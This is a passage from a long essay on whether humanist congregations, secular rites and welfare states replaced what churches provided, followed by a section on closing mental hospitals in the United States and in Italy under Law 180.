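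Some humanists still see their task as criticizing religion. They argue that once religion has lost its legal privileges, people can find friends and moral guidance wherever they like, and that a humanist congregation would only bring back the conformity they wanted to escape. Tom Flynn, who edited the American magazine *Free Inquiry* for many years, refused even to celebrate Christmas. Other humanists call their outlook a "life stance", meaning a set of convictions that guides a person's life as a religion would, and point out that a family with no religion still has to hold a funeral.

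If the replacement thesis is right, the humanists who offered a way of life should have drawn more people away from religion than those who offered only criticism.

### Comte and Adler

In the 1850s, the French philosopher Auguste Comte designed the most complete replacement for religion. He believed science had made God unbelievable but that society would fall apart without shared devotion, so his Religion of Humanity directed worship towards humankind. The biologist T. H. Huxley called it "Catholicism minus Christianity". It had priests, nine sacraments and a calendar of thirteen months named after figures such as Moses, Aristotle and Shakespeare.

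Comte's followers opened small congregations in France, Britain and Brazil. In Brazil his ideas appealed to army officers and politicians, who put the words "Order and Progress" on the national flag in 1889. But few Brazilians joined his church, since believers already had sacraments and most sceptics did not want any.

Felix Adler copied much less. He had trained to follow his father as a rabbi in New York, but lost his faith in a personal God and founded the Society for Ethical Culture in 1876. Members met on Sundays for music and a lecture, and could believe what they liked about God as long as they put ethics first. Their slogan was "deed, not creed". The society soon sent nurses to poor people's homes and opened a free kindergarten and a school for workers' children. In 1886 Adler's colleague Stanton Coit founded the first American settlement house, where educated volunteers lived and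 worked among the poor.

Ethical Culture still has only about two dozen American societies and a few thousand members. Its charitable work spread much further than its meetings, because other charities and later governments also paid for kindergartens, home nursing and social work, which people could use without joining anything. Adler's school for workers' children survives as an expensive private school. In Britain, ethical societies formed a union in 1896 that became Humanists UK, which now concentrates on campaigns and ceremonies.

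### The Sunday Assembly

Sanderson Jones and Pippa Evans, two British comedians, held the first Sunday Assembly in London in January 2013. According to Atheist Republic's *Atheist "Sunday Assembly" Face Challenges Amidst Pandemic*, they wanted to do something like church that was totally secular. A typical service lasted about an hour. The congregation sang pop songs with a live band, then heard a poem, a guest speaker and a personal story from a member. There was a moment of reflection and a collection, and people stayed afterwards for refreshments. Purdue University's *Church without God* mentions one assembly at which an astronomer spoke about NASA's mission to Pluto.

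The idea spread quickly to about 70 congregations, or 80 by the count in RE:ONLINE's *Sunday Assembly*, but the movement then shrank. Faith Hill reported in *The Atlantic* in 2019, as quoted by the Catholic Herald, that monthly attendance had fallen from about 5,000 in 2016 to 3,500 in 2018, and that the number of chapters had fallen from 70 to about 40 in three years. After the Covid-19 pandemic began, Atheist Republic reported that fewer than half of about 70 congregations were still active. That total does not match Hill's pre-pandemic count of 40, but the figures suggest that fewer than 35 congregations survived the pandemic. The Simple Pastor's *The struggles of church without God*, a Christian blog post, observes that many single American churches are bigger than the whole movement.

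Volunteers ran the local congregations, and Sunday Assembly once said it had only two paid staff. A church usually has a building and a minister whose job is to keep it going when volunteers get tired. The Assembly had to find rooms, bands and speakers for each meeting. The pandemic then stopped the singing and shared meals that had brought people in. Religion News Service describes a former Baptist music director in Nashville who kept donating monthly and missed the potluck. Most congregations could not count on many people like him.

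Members also disagreed about what the Assembly was for. It wanted to welcome people whatever they believed, so it avoided attacking religion. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Sunday Assembly Timeline*, several New York board members wanted a more openly atheist group and left to form the Godless Revival. In research summarised by RE:ONLINE, many attenders described themselves publicly as indifferent to religion but were more firmly non-religious in private. A clearer position on religion might have inspired these attenders more, but it would have driven others away.

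Hill's explanation was that a wish to belong "is not enough, in itself, to create a sense of home". Older evidence partly supports her. The anthropologists Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler studied 83 American communes, most founded in the nineteenth century, and found that religious communes lasted longer the more they demanded of their members, but secular ones did not. The Sunday Assembly asked very little of people, but on this evidence a stricter version might not have lasted longer.

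People who did attend seem to have benefited. Two psychologists surveyed 92 of them, mostly in the United States and Britain, every month for six months in 2015 about their wellbeing, loneliness and how they spent their time. Only 51 completed all six surveys. Those who spent more time in the Assembly's small groups, such as book clubs and choirs, later reported higher wellbeing. Ten hours a month in these groups was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale.

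Attending the Sunday service itself had no detectable effect on wellbeing, nor did time spent in other organisations. The link with small groups appeared only among men, and the groups had no detectable effect on loneliness. On average, participants had 7.5 close relationships and had made 1.2 of them through the Assembly, about as many friends as American churchgoers report having in their congregations. But participants had chosen to attend and to answer the survey, so the results cannot predict how a secular congregation would affect anyone else.

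In a study published in 2021, Sarah Charles and colleagues questioned people before and after Sunday Assembly meetings and Christian services. Feelings of closeness to others rose by similar amounts in both. The Assembly could evidently do part of what a church does for those who attend but, like the temperance coffee houses, it had trouble keeping enough of them coming.

### Confirmation without a church

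Humanist ceremonies have done far better, especially in Norway. Lutheran teenagers traditionally confirm their baptism at about 14 or 15, after a course of instruction, and their families hold a party. *Buddhistisk konfirmasjon* (Kleive, 2022) explains that church confirmation was compulsory in Norway from 1736 to 1912. Non-believers held the first civil confirmation in Oslo in May 1951, and such ceremonies later became a core activity of the Norwegian Humanist Association, founded in 1956.

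Teenagers who choose a humanist confirmation first take a course in ethics, critical thinking, identity and human rights. The Humanist's *Why a Humanist Confirmation?* describes a ceremony in Oslo City Hall with concert music, speeches and many participants in embroidered national costume. Their grandparents would have found most of it familiar, apart from the content of the course and speeches.

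Humanists International's *One in six chooses Humanist Confirmation in Norway* (2009) reports that 9,861 teenagers, or 15.7 percent, had a humanist confirmation that year. It describes this as a share of everyone taking confirmation, but it seems more likely to be a share of the whole age group. The humanist share was about 19 percent of 15-year-olds in 2018, and The Humanist reports more than 20 percent in 2026. The church's share fell from 61.5 percent in 2015 to 47.6 percent in 2024, according to Statistics Norway's *Church of Norway*.

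The humanist ceremony gained only a few percentage points while church confirmation lost fourteen. Church membership also fell from 73 to 62 percent of the population over the same nine years, partly because more residents came from families that had never belonged to the church. Teenagers switching to the humanist ceremony therefore cannot explain most of the decline in church confirmation.

Wanting the ceremony has little to do with belief. Kleive describes a Buddhist confirmation that began in 2020 with 13 participants. Many young people from Buddhist families had previously taken the humanist course, and one girl said she wanted a confirmation because so many others at her school were having one. In a December 2025 survey of almost six thousand members of the Church of Norway, 20 percent were certain that God does not exist and 16 percent were certain that God does, yet 69 percent favoured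 church confirmation (Interia's *Większość członków Kościoła Norwegii nie wierzy w istnienie Boga*). Humanists therefore compete with a church that already offers ceremonies to people who do not believe.

The Norwegian association had advantages that the Sunday Assembly lacked. People already wanted the ceremony it offered, and they needed it only once. New Humanist's *Norwegian nous* adds that the strength of the Lutheran Church made an alternative seem worth joining, and that humanists received public money as religious minorities did. The state still pays them the same grant per member as it pays the Church of Norway (Humanists International's *Norwegian scheme for state support to faith and lifestance organizations under reform* (2025)).

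Confirmation also brings in members. Humanists International describes a woman who became the association's 150,000th member when her daughter reached confirmation age. She had taken humanist confirmation herself 26 years earlier and had meant to join ever since. The association had stopped charging a membership fee in 2021, so membership alone is a weak measure of how involved people are.

Neighbouring Denmark shows that a popular Christian rite does not automatically produce a secular one. A group in Copenhagen held a civil confirmation in 1915, long before Oslo did, but organised ceremonies declined in the 1970s. The Danish humanist society Humanistisk Samfund counted 11 humanist confirmations in 2010 and 565 in 2023. Euronews (2026) reports that the church ceremony still dominates, and cites a bank survey which estimated that parents spent an average of 39,000 kroner (over €5,000) on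 the party. Some families hold the party without any confirmation.

In Sweden, about three in four young people were confirmed in church in the early 1970s, but only about a fifth are now. Newsworthy reports that the decline was greatest in rural areas. Swedish humanists run summer camps as an alternative, but these have attracted only about a hundred people a year. Most Swedish teenagers now grow up without any such ceremony, so a rite of passage can largely disappear without a replacement even where most people once went through it.

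Weddings and funerals are harder to do without. Christian Today's *Humanist weddings may outnumber Protestant ones in Northern Ireland* reports that 29 percent of Scottish weddings are humanist. In Norway, 81 percent of people who died in 2024 had a church funeral, far above the share of teenagers taking church confirmation. Older people are more likely to be church members, which explains some of the gap. Relatives also have only a few days to arrange a funeral, so they may well choose the form they know.

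### Rites built by the state

Communist governments tried to replace religious ceremonies by decree. German freethinkers had held a secular youth ceremony, the *Jugendweihe* or "youth consecration", since the nineteenth century. In 1954 East Germany's ruling party took it over and made it a pledge of loyalty to socialism. Fewer than a fifth of the age group took part in 1955, but by 1960 more than four-fifths did. Teenagers who refused risked being barred from upper secondary school or university. Protestant leaders at first told families that a child could not have both a *Jugendweihe* and a confirmation, and many families gave up confirmation.

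The Jugendweihe outlasted the East German state, which suggests that more than fear had sustained it. Attendance dropped when the state fell, but private associations soon revived the ceremony without the political pledge. By 1990 many parents had gone through it themselves, so it was already a family tradition. One estimate from the 2000s put participation at 60 to 70 percent of young people in the eastern states. The Humanist Association of Germany, one of several organisers, had about 10,300 participants across the country in 2025 (Humanists International, *A Successful End to the 2025 Season*, 2025).

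This is the clearest case of a secular rite displacing a religious one, but much of the displacement was due to coercion. About nine in ten East Germans belonged to a church in 1950, and only about three in ten did by the end of the 1980s. The state also punished religious commitment in many other ways, so nobody can say how much of that fall was due to the ceremony.

The Soviet Union was slow to adopt secular rituals. The historian Victoria Smolkin describes in *A Sacred Space Is Never Empty* (2018) how the Bolsheviks first expected religion to die out once they had broken the church's power and educated the public. Activists tried "red" weddings and baptisms in the 1920s, but these remained marginal. Between 1958 and 1964, Nikita Khrushchev's government closed thousands of churches and stepped up atheist propaganda, yet officials kept finding that people had their children baptised, including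 people who did not seem to believe.

Party officials in effect adopted the replacement thesis when they concluded that criticism of religion had left an empty space. They opened wedding palaces, designed ceremonies for naming babies and receiving a first passport, and in 1964 held a conference on socialist rituals. Some of the ceremonies became popular, especially weddings, which gave couples an attractive hall and music. But people could enjoy them without becoming convinced atheists. Smolkin argues that the party ended up facing widespread indifference to its own ideology as well as to religion. In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev allowed the Orthodox Church to celebrate the thousandth anniversary of Christianity among the eastern Slavs, with official support.

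Religious identity returned in Russia in a way it never did in eastern Germany. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reported that the share of Russians calling themselves Orthodox rose from 31 percent in 1991 to 72 percent in 2008, but the share attending services at least monthly rose only from 2 to 7 percent. After the Soviet national identity failed, Orthodoxy offered Russians another, which wedding palaces were never meant to do. East Germans could adopt a West German identity that did not depend on churchgoing.

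### Decline without a replacement

Religion declined in Western Europe and North America even though very few people there ever joined a secular congregation. In the British Social Attitudes survey, the share of people with no religion rose from 31 percent in 1983 to about half in the late 2010s. Gallup found that membership of a church, synagogue or mosque in the United States fell from 70 percent of adults in 1999 to 47 percent in 2020. Tens of millions of Americans had stopped belonging to a religious congregation, while the Sunday Assembly attracted about 5,000 people a month worldwide.

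Much of the decline in religion happened because children never took up their parents' faith. In a 2005 analysis of British surveys, David Voas and Alasdair Crockett found that two religious parents had only about an even chance of passing on their faith, while two non-religious parents nearly always passed on their lack of one. People who grow up outside a church have no congregation to miss, which may be why the decline has not needed anything to prevent relapse, unlike abstinence among people who remember drinking.

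The theory that people must replace religious belief with something else fits this case poorly. Many non-religious people hold vague spiritual ideas, but few have adopted another creed with its own doctrine. Societies also did not lose their morals as religion declined. Norway and Denmark have high social trust and little violent crime, though both are also wealthy and well governed, and have centuries of Lutheran schooling behind them. Families, schools and courts were already teaching people how to behave alongside the churches.

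Ordinary leisure took over some of the time people had spent in church. Many American states once banned most shops from opening on Sundays. In *The Church Versus the Mall* (2008), Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman studied what happened when states repealed these laws. Churchgoing and donations fell after repeal, and the researchers found no sign that attendance had been dropping in those states beforehand. Heavy drinking also increased among people who had been religious, closing about half the gap in heavy drinking between them and non-religious people. Shopping gave them something else to do on Sunday mornings but evidently did not replace everything church had done for them.

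### The welfare state and church charity

Governments took over much of the churches' work for the poor. American churches were important providers of relief until the New Deal, the programme of public spending that Franklin Roosevelt began in 1933. Gruber and Hungerman (2007) compared New Deal spending in different states with the charitable spending of six large Christian denominations.

Simply comparing federal aid with church spending across states could mislead, because a state in deep trouble might receive more aid while its churches ran out of money. The researchers therefore used differences in aid that came from the political strength of each state's members of Congress, which had little to do with how its churches were faring. They estimated that the New Deal reduced church charitable spending by about 30 percent, enough to explain nearly all of its decline between 1933 and 1939.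 That reduction equalled only about 3 percent of what the government spent on aid to the poor.

Churches can also replace some government welfare when it is cut. In 1996 Congress cut welfare for immigrants who were not citizens. Hungerman (2005) compared Presbyterian congregations in places with many such immigrants to those in places with few, and estimated that churches increased their charitable spending by roughly 20 to 40 cents for each dollar the government cut. People who lost benefits were still worse off overall.

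Both studies measured church budgets, not how many people prayed or attended. The political scientists Anthony Gill and Erik Lundsgaarde found in 2004 that countries with higher welfare spending had lower church attendance, possibly because some people had gone to church partly for help or security. But rich countries also have more education and more things to do on Sundays, which could also explain lower attendance. Welfare spending is a well-supported explanation for the fall in church charity, but only a plausible one for the fall in attendance.

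Socialist parties, trade unions, liberals and many Christians, rather than humanists, built these welfare states, usually for reasons unrelated to religion. As with the soft drinks that replaced beer, the replacement came from organisations with more money than the movement could have raised.

### Has the decline stopped?

The decline of Christianity in the United States has at least paused. Pew's large survey of 2023–24 found that 62 percent of adults were Christian, down from 78 percent in 2007, but the figure had stayed between 60 and 64 percent since 2019. The Secular Vote's *Three key facts about the secular adult population* (2026) cites a separate survey in which 28 percent of adults were secular, about the same as the year before. The pause may not last, because Pew found only 46 percent of the youngest adults were Christian, compared with 80 percent of the oldest.

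In Spain, the share of people aged 15 to 29 who call themselves Catholic rose from 31.6 percent in 2020 to 45 percent in 2025, though this includes people who do not practise (Catholic Herald, 2026). In Finland, 67 percent of boys and 56 percent of girls preparing for confirmation in 2025 believed in God, and belief had been growing (Korhonen, 2025, *Belief in God among youth is still growing rapidly in Finland*). The Finnish survey leaves out the quarter of young people who do not attend confirmation classes.

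Such reports can be unreliable. In Britain, the Bible Society claimed a "Quiet Revival" among young people based on YouGov polling, but YouGov retracted the data in 2026. Humanists UK then published an analysis of a different survey, arguing that young people's move away from religion is permanent (Kamman, 2026, *Young people leading the charge on non-religious identity, analysis claims*). The Bible Society and Humanists UK both have an interest in whether young people are religious.

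Norwegians had the same argument in one week of September 2026. *1 av 3 unge tror på Gud* (Bogen, 2026), published by the public broadcaster, reported that a third of young people believed in God and that the share had grown strongly. Days later, the research institute KIFO compared its 2019 and 2025 surveys of people aged 18 to 30 and found no general revival. *Nytt KIFO-notat om bibellesning og religiøsitet blant unge* (Holmstad, 2026) reported that fewer young adults than before called themselves religious, but fewer also called themselves non-religious. More chose "neither", and a growing share of that group did not believe in God. Young people may have become more open to religion, or less interested in taking a side.

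On the available evidence, the long decline has slowed or paused in several countries and may have partly reversed among young people in a few. There is very little sign of a return to weekly churchgoing.

### Loneliness and lost charity

Losing the company of a church has probably harmed some people. Chaeyoon Lim and Robert Putnam found in 2010 that religious Americans were more satisfied with their lives mainly because they had friends in their congregation, and private belief made little difference. In a study of about 75,000 American nurses, women who attended services more than once a week were a third less likely to die over 16 years than those who never went. The researchers accounted for earlier health and habits, but women who could get to church that often may still have been healthier in ways the study missed.

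How much people lose by leaving religion depends on what else their society offers. Ed Diener and colleagues, using surveys from more than 150 countries, found in 2011 that religious people were happier than others mainly where life was hard and most people were religious. In prosperous, secular countries the two groups were about equally happy. A Dane who stops going to church still has health care, a pension and a good chance of meeting people at a publicly supported sports club, while an American in a poor town who does the same may lose the only group whose members would notice if something went wrong.

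The loss of religious charity is a weaker objection. Religious organisations received more than half of American donations in the early 1980s and receive less than a quarter now, but total giving has stayed near 2 percent of national income. Much of the money given to churches pays for clergy and buildings. Where the state has taken over relief for the poor, as in Scandinavia, the income of the poor no longer depends on how many people attend church. Where it has not, they remain exposed, as were the American immigrants who lost benefits in 1996.

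Humanist organisations were too small to have caused most of the decline of religion, so they deserve only a little of the blame for loneliness or the credit for people's freedom from religious authority. That freedom is a welfare gain, since a divorced or gay person in a strict parish could find its company worse than being alone. But humanists who thought people would easily find friends elsewhere were too optimistic. Of everything churches provided, regular company most needed replacing, and neither humanists nor governments have found a way to provide it to large numbers of people.

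## Closing the asylums in the United States and Italy

Unlike people who stopped going to church, many patients who left a mental hospital had no home or income, since the hospital had housed and fed them for years. After the Second World War, reformers in the United States and Italy set out to end long confinement in these hospitals, a change historians call deinstitutionalisation. Italy banned new admissions to mental hospitals and slowly built a national network of other services. The United States had no national ban, paid for about half of the community clinics it had planned, and left much of the remaining care to nursing homes and families.

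### What the asylum provided

*Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* (Pollack, Frank and Glied, 2026) lists what American state hospitals gave their patients: housing, food, basic care, psychiatric treatment and some medical care. A single organisation coordinated all of this, which proved very hard to reproduce elsewhere. The hospitals also provided custody, which served other people by keeping patients who might be violent or disruptive away from their families and neighbours, though not from other patients. Even at their peak, the hospitals held only about 7 to 12 percent of Americans with severe mental illness, and many of the others lived with relatives.

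Critics had plenty of evidence of abuse, including forced labour, lobotomies and the confinement of people who had no need to be there. The sociologist Erving Goffman, who spent a year observing a large hospital in Washington, argued in *Asylums* (1961) that long confinement itself damaged people, because staff controlled every hour of a patient's day and tended to treat complaints as symptoms. If he was right, releasing patients would in itself help them. Mechanic and Rochefort (1990), in *Deinstitutionalization*, agree that research documented the harm hospitals did, but think reformers had little evidence for their belief that community programmes could prevent mental illness.

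Italian asylums operated under a 1904 law whose main purpose was to remove people who seemed dangerous or indecent. Citizens could report one another, but until 1968 they could not ask to be admitted for treatment. Patients lost the right to vote. The asylum's director decided when they could leave, and a patient in Gorizia said that most left in a coffin (Badano, 2024, *The Basaglia Law. Returning dignity to psychiatric patients*).

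### Why American hospitals emptied

State and county mental hospitals had 558,922 residents at the end of 1955, 475,202 in 1965 and 193,436 in 1975. By January 2025, state psychiatric hospitals had 36,542.

The number of residents in American mental hospitals fell by only 15 percent in the decade to 1965, compared with 59 percent in the next. The usual explanation for the decline is antipsychotic drugs, which arrived in the mid-1950s, controlled the most disturbing symptoms and made staff more willing to unlock wards. Hospitals were also more willing to discharge people after 1955, but many patients had nowhere to live and no money to live on.

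New federal programmes gave states a financial reason to move patients out of mental institutions. Until the mid-1960s, states paid almost the whole cost of long-term care for people with mental illness. Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes that Congress created in 1965, would not pay for adults under 65 in mental institutions, but it would pay at least half the bill for a patient in a nursing home. A state could therefore save money by moving elderly patients to nursing homes. In 1972 Congress also created Supplemental Security Income, a small payment to disabled people that could cover a room in a boarding house.

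Mechanic and Rochefort cite statistical work by William Gronfein, who found that hospital populations fell faster in states that made more use of Medicaid, especially to pay nursing homes. He found no such link with the introduction of drugs or the activity of community clinics. This does not rule out an effect from drugs, because they reached every state at roughly the same time and comparing states would not reveal an effect they all shared. Drugs probably made discharge possible for many patients, and federal payments then gave states a reason to discharge them.

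Reformers argued against the asylums, and lawyers who had worked for civil rights in the 1960s began to challenge the rules for committing people to hospital in court. In California, a conservative legislator who was worried about the cost of dilapidated hospitals joined liberals to pass a law restricting commitment (*Failure to treat*). Such allies could agree to empty the hospitals without agreeing on how much to spend afterwards.

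Nursing homes became the largest default replacement. By the late 1980s they had about 1.5 million residents, of whom 30 to 75 percent had a serious psychiatric disorder or dementia, depending on the definition. Boarding homes, halfway houses and supervised flats housed perhaps another 300,000 to 400,000 people with chronic mental illness. General hospitals took over most short stays. State hospitals admitted more people in 1970 (384,511) than in 1955 (178,003), but kept them for much less time.

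### Half a network of clinics

The United States planned a replacement for its asylums. In February 1963 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to fund community mental health centres, and set a goal of halving the number of hospital patients within ten or twenty years. Congress passed the Community Mental Health Act that year, but the act paid only for buildings. Funding for staff did not come until 1965, according to Psychiatry Online's *Battles Over Money, Mission Limited CMHCs' Success* (2004).

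Each centre had to offer inpatient, outpatient and emergency care, partial hospitalisation, and education for the community. Centres did not have to provide housing, or rehabilitation for people who had spent years in hospital. Henry Foley and Steven Sharfstein concluded in their history of the programme that most centres never developed even minimal aftercare for discharged patients. The federal government had also bypassed the state agencies that ran the hospitals, so neither side had to coordinate with the other. Many centres concentrated on people with milder problems.

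Planners had estimated that the country needed 1,500 centres, but by 1980 the government had funded just over 700. By then the hospital population had fallen by three-quarters, far more than Kennedy had aimed for.

The centres did help some people. *The effect of failed community mental health centers* compares death rates across counties as centres opened between 1971 and 1981. Among non-white residents, a centre reduced suicide by 8 percent and homicide by 14 percent, while white residents' death rates changed little. These effects are large for a programme that most people consider a failure, but they do not show that the centres took over the hospitals' work.

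President Richard Nixon tried to phase out the programme in 1972, but Congress kept it going. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed cutting the funds by a quarter and turning them into a block grant, a lump sum that states could spend with few federal conditions. Congress repealed the 1963 scheme with effect from that October (GovInfo). *A Preliminary Assessment of the Impact of Block Grants* reports that, of 36 centres in eight states, most were receiving less federal money and many had cut staff and services. But nearly nine in ten of the federally funded centres were still open a decade later.

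Discharged patients lost other support in the same years. The government reviewed its disability rolls and ended benefits for many people with mental illness, though courts later restored many of those benefits. It also cut housing subsidies. States had emptied their hospitals relying on these programmes to support former patients, and could not easily reopen the wards when the programmes shrank.

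### Gorizia and Trieste

Franco Basaglia, a psychiatrist from Venice, took over the asylum in Gorizia, on the Yugoslav border, in 1961. He borrowed the "therapeutic community" from the British psychiatrist Maxwell Jones, who had given patients a say in how their hospital ran. Basaglia and his colleagues unlocked the wards, stopped shock treatments and held assemblies that anyone could attend. But the right-wing parties that dominated the town opposed services outside the hospital, so patients had little help in leaving it.

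Basaglia and his team described the experiment in *L'istituzione negata* ("The Institution Denied", 1968), which became a bestseller among the students then protesting against Italian institutions of every kind. Opponents could point to two patients who killed relatives after their release, and prosecutors twice charged Basaglia with manslaughter (Ronchetti, Toffolutti and colleagues, *The quantification of the psychiatric revolution*, 2020). Courts acquitted him.

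In the 1970s he moved to Trieste, where he could do what he had been unable to do in Gorizia. His team opened mental health centres in the city while they emptied the wards, so patients had somewhere to get help as they left. They also tried to win over the neighbours. Patients paraded through the streets behind a big blue horse, built in the asylum and filled with pieces of paper on which they had written their dreams.

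Other cities tried their own versions. In Parma, the main opposition came from the hospital's staff, since the asylum was one of the city's main sources of wealth. Like the American breweries, it provided jobs whether or not it was good for the people it served.

### What Law 180 required

Parliament acted in a hurry because the small Radical Party had collected enough signatures for a referendum on abolishing the 1904 law. Abolition would leave the asylums with no legal basis, while a vote to keep the law might make reform impossible for years. The Communists and Christian Democrats therefore agreed on a replacement, and parliamentary health committees approved it in less than a month without a full debate. Bruno Orsini, a psychiatrist and Christian Democrat who disagreed with Basaglia on several points, did the most to get it passed. The new law, Law 180, took effect in May 1978.

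From that moment, mental hospitals could not admit anyone who had not been a patient before, and nobody could build a new one. Former patients could return for only about two more years. People in an acute crisis would go to wards of no more than 15 beds in general hospitals. Everyone else would use new community services, each covering an area of 50,000 to 200,000 people, as *Mental healthcare in South Tyrol* explains. Existing residents could stay while the asylums gradually closed.

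The law also made voluntary treatment the rule. A doctor could seek compulsory admission only if a patient needed urgent care, refused it, and could not get it outside hospital. *Mental health law*, a comparison of Italy and Britain, adds that a second doctor from the public health service had to assess the patient. The mayor then had to authorise the admission, which initially lasted up to seven days.

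Few of the new services existed when the law passed, and each region could decide how to spend its share of the money. By 1984, according to a national survey, there were 236 new hospital units with 3,113 beds, about 60 percent of the number planned.

Italy's asylums emptied slowly. *Forty years without mental hospitals in Italy* (Barbui, Papola and Saraceno, 2018) reports that they held 78,538 people in 1978 and about half as many in 1987. Parliament later set a deadline of December 1996 for closing the rest (Cento, 2001, *Modifiche alla legge 13 maggio 1978, n. 180*), but 7,704 people remained in 1998 and the last hospitals closed around 2000. American mental hospitals had emptied slightly faster between 1965 and 1975 without a national ban.

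### Italy after the asylums

Italy and the United States had similar total numbers of psychiatric beds in the mid-2010s, but in different settings, according to World Health Organization figures cited by Barbui and colleagues. Italy had about 57 beds per 100,000 people, with none in public mental hospitals, 11 in general hospitals and 46 in community residences. The United States had about 56, with 19 in public mental hospitals, 14 in general hospitals and 22 in community residences. The American figures exclude people with mental illness in nursing homes.

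Italy's residences are much smaller than the asylums. Around 2017 it had 2,346 of them, with an average of 11 beds each (*Self-harm behaviour and externally-directed aggression in psychiatric outpatients*). But the average stay was more than two years, and in Veneto it was more than six. In one national survey, almost half of the residents did nothing all day, not even household tasks. Barbui and colleagues worry that the residences have become "homes for life" and could move back towards custodial care.

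Services also vary greatly between regions, though the differences are not simply between the rich north and the poor south.

| Region, 2015 | People treated per 10,000 | Ward admissions per 10,000 | Compulsory admissions per 10,000 | Patients seen within 30 days of discharge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Friuli Venezia Giulia (north-east) | 117 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 70% |
| Veneto (north-east) | 143 | 28.7 | 1.0 | 35% |
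| Emilia-Romagna (north) | 206 | 26.8 | 2.6 | 57% |
| Marche (centre) | 159 | 24.3 | 5.7 | 50% |
| Campania (south) | 139 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 58% |
| Sicily (south) | 186 | 28.4 | 3.1 | 43% |
| Italy | 159 | 21.9 | 1.7 | 49% |

Friuli Venezia Giulia, which contains both Gorizia and Trieste, used hospital wards least and had one of the lowest rates of compulsory treatment. This may be because reformers there built services first, but a region willing to give Basaglia a free hand in the 1970s may also have differed from the others in other ways.

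Across Italy, compulsory admissions fell from more than 20,000 in 1978 to fewer than 9,000 in 2015. In England, detentions were rising, and more than half of admissions to psychiatric hospitals were involuntary. Italy reduced compulsory admissions with only about 8 psychiatrists per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in France, and spent about 5 percent of its health budget on mental health, less than half the French share. L'Indipendente's *Il labirinto di leggi che regola la psichiatria in Italia* (2026) reports that 726,062 people had at least one contact with community psychiatric services in 2023.

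Researchers disagree about whether suicides rose in Italy after the law. Barbui and colleagues call the rate stable, at 7.1 per 100,000 people in 1978 and 6.3 in 2012. But it had risen to 8.8 by 1985, while the asylums were emptying and many services did not yet exist. Ronchetti and colleagues, who studied the years 1975 to 1984, estimate that after the law suicides increased by 29 percent among people aged 15 to 44 and 45 percent among those aged 45 to 74.

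Ronchetti and colleagues' main comparison sets suicide before the law against suicide after it in every region at once, so anything else that changed in Italy at the time could look like an effect of the law. Suicide was also rising in France in those years. They found no significant increase in nine regions where their data showed no closures during the period, but the nine include Tuscany and Lazio, which had closed all their asylums immediately in 1978, so the group doesn't show what happened without closures. When they used the share of asylums closed in each region instead, they found a clear increase among younger people, a small one among men, and none among women or older people. A temporary rise caused by missing services is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

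### Prisons and homelessness

Many people believe that closing the asylums left large numbers of mentally ill people on the streets or in the prisons that today's abolitionists want to close. This could have happened to the discharged patients themselves, or to a later generation because no hospital would keep them for long.

Winkler, Barrett and colleagues tested the first possibility in *Deinstitutionalised patients, homelessness and imprisonment* (2016), which collected 23 studies that followed long-stay patients after discharge. Fifteen found no homelessness. Of the 18 that tracked imprisonment, 11 found none. The American and Italian studies are below, along with the largest one from London.

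| Place and years of discharge | Patients | Became homeless | Went to prison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| London, 1985–93 | 737 | 7 | 2 |
| Philadelphia, 1988–93 | 321 | 6 | not recorded |
| Indiana, 1994 | 303 | 0–7 | 4 |
| Rhode Island, 1980–86 | 64 | 0 | 1 |
| Turin area, 1998–2002 | 176 | 0 | not recorded |
| Milan area, 1998–99 | 163 | 1 | not recorded |
| Como, 1999 | 97 | 1 | 0 |

Most of the studies that recorded patients' preferences also found that patients preferred life outside. But none of the American patients left hospital before 1980, so the studies do not cover the large wave of discharges between 1965 and 1975, when planning was probably at its worst. In a reply to the review, *Deinstitutionalisation, imprisonment and homelessness* argues that studies following former patients cannot refute studies of whole populations, because many people who go to prison have had recent, shorter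 stays in psychiatric hospitals.

Raphael and Stoll (2013) give the best estimate for whole populations in *Assessing the Contribution of the Deinstitutionalization of the Mentally Ill*. They found no sign that people moved from hospitals to prisons between 1950 and 1980, although hospitals lost most of their patients in those years. They did find a shift between 1980 and 2000, largest among white men, that accounted for 4 to 7 percent of the growth in incarceration. Other causes, above all harsher sentencing, explain the rest. But the number of prisoners rose so much that even this small share meant tens of thousands of people who would once have been in hospital.

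In *The Road to Hell Is Paved with Good Intentions*, the legal scholar Corinna Barrett Lain blames this shift on the failure to build community care. The dates fit that view fairly well, since prisons began to take people in only after the cuts of the early 1980s, but sentencing also changed in those years.

The evidence on homelessness is less precise. In studies from the 1980s, between a quarter and a half of homeless Americans had significant psychiatric symptoms, and 11 to 33 percent had been in a psychiatric hospital. Mechanic and Rochefort point out that nobody knows how many of them would have been long-term patients under the old rules. They consider deinstitutionalisation one of several causes, along with poverty and the loss of cheap housing.

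Italy kept separate forensic hospitals for offenders with mental illness long after 1978. These held 1,424 people in 1980 and 1,264 in 2012. The government then replaced them with small secure residences, and Carabellese and Parente (2025) regard the residences as a success in *The Italian general psychiatry and forensic psychiatry treatment model*. In 2016 the residences held 541 people, and psychiatric units in prisons held another 201. The total had fallen, but it depends partly on how many places the state provides. Italy also has no national figures on mental illness among ordinary prisoners, so some people may have ended up in ordinary prisons without being counted.

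### The argument over Law 180

Italian critics have repeatedly tried to amend Law 180. According to a Senate bill written 18 years after the reform, emptier hospitals did not prove success, because many former patients had died and others had gone back to their families, to a few supervised residences or to the street. A bill in the lower house said the law ignored chronic illness and dealt superficially with people who refuse treatment.

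Both complaints have some merit. The law let a mayor and two doctors detain someone during a short crisis, but it left families to cope with a relative who was ill for decades and wanted no help. Defenders of the law blame the regions that never built what it required. Forum Salute Mentale's *Proposta di legge "181"*, a bill named to mark one step beyond Law 180, kept the ban on asylums and the limits on compulsion, and was meant to build on the law's promise of care outside hospital.

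The figures support the defenders on compulsion, since Friuli Venezia Giulia uses force far less than Marche under the same law. They do not resolve the complaint about families, because none of them measures relatives' unpaid work. American planners also overlooked this work when they assumed that relatives could cope with little help, which was "a major mistake" according to a report that Psychiatry Online summarises.

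### Timing and money

Trieste opened its centres while it emptied its asylum, and this seems to have worked best. Italy as a whole banned admissions first and built services over the next two decades. Existing patients could stay in the asylums, so the risk fell mainly on people who became ill after 1978 in regions that had built little. But waiting for every region to be ready would have let the slowest ones keep their asylums open indefinitely, and even with the ban, the last asylums took 22 years to close.

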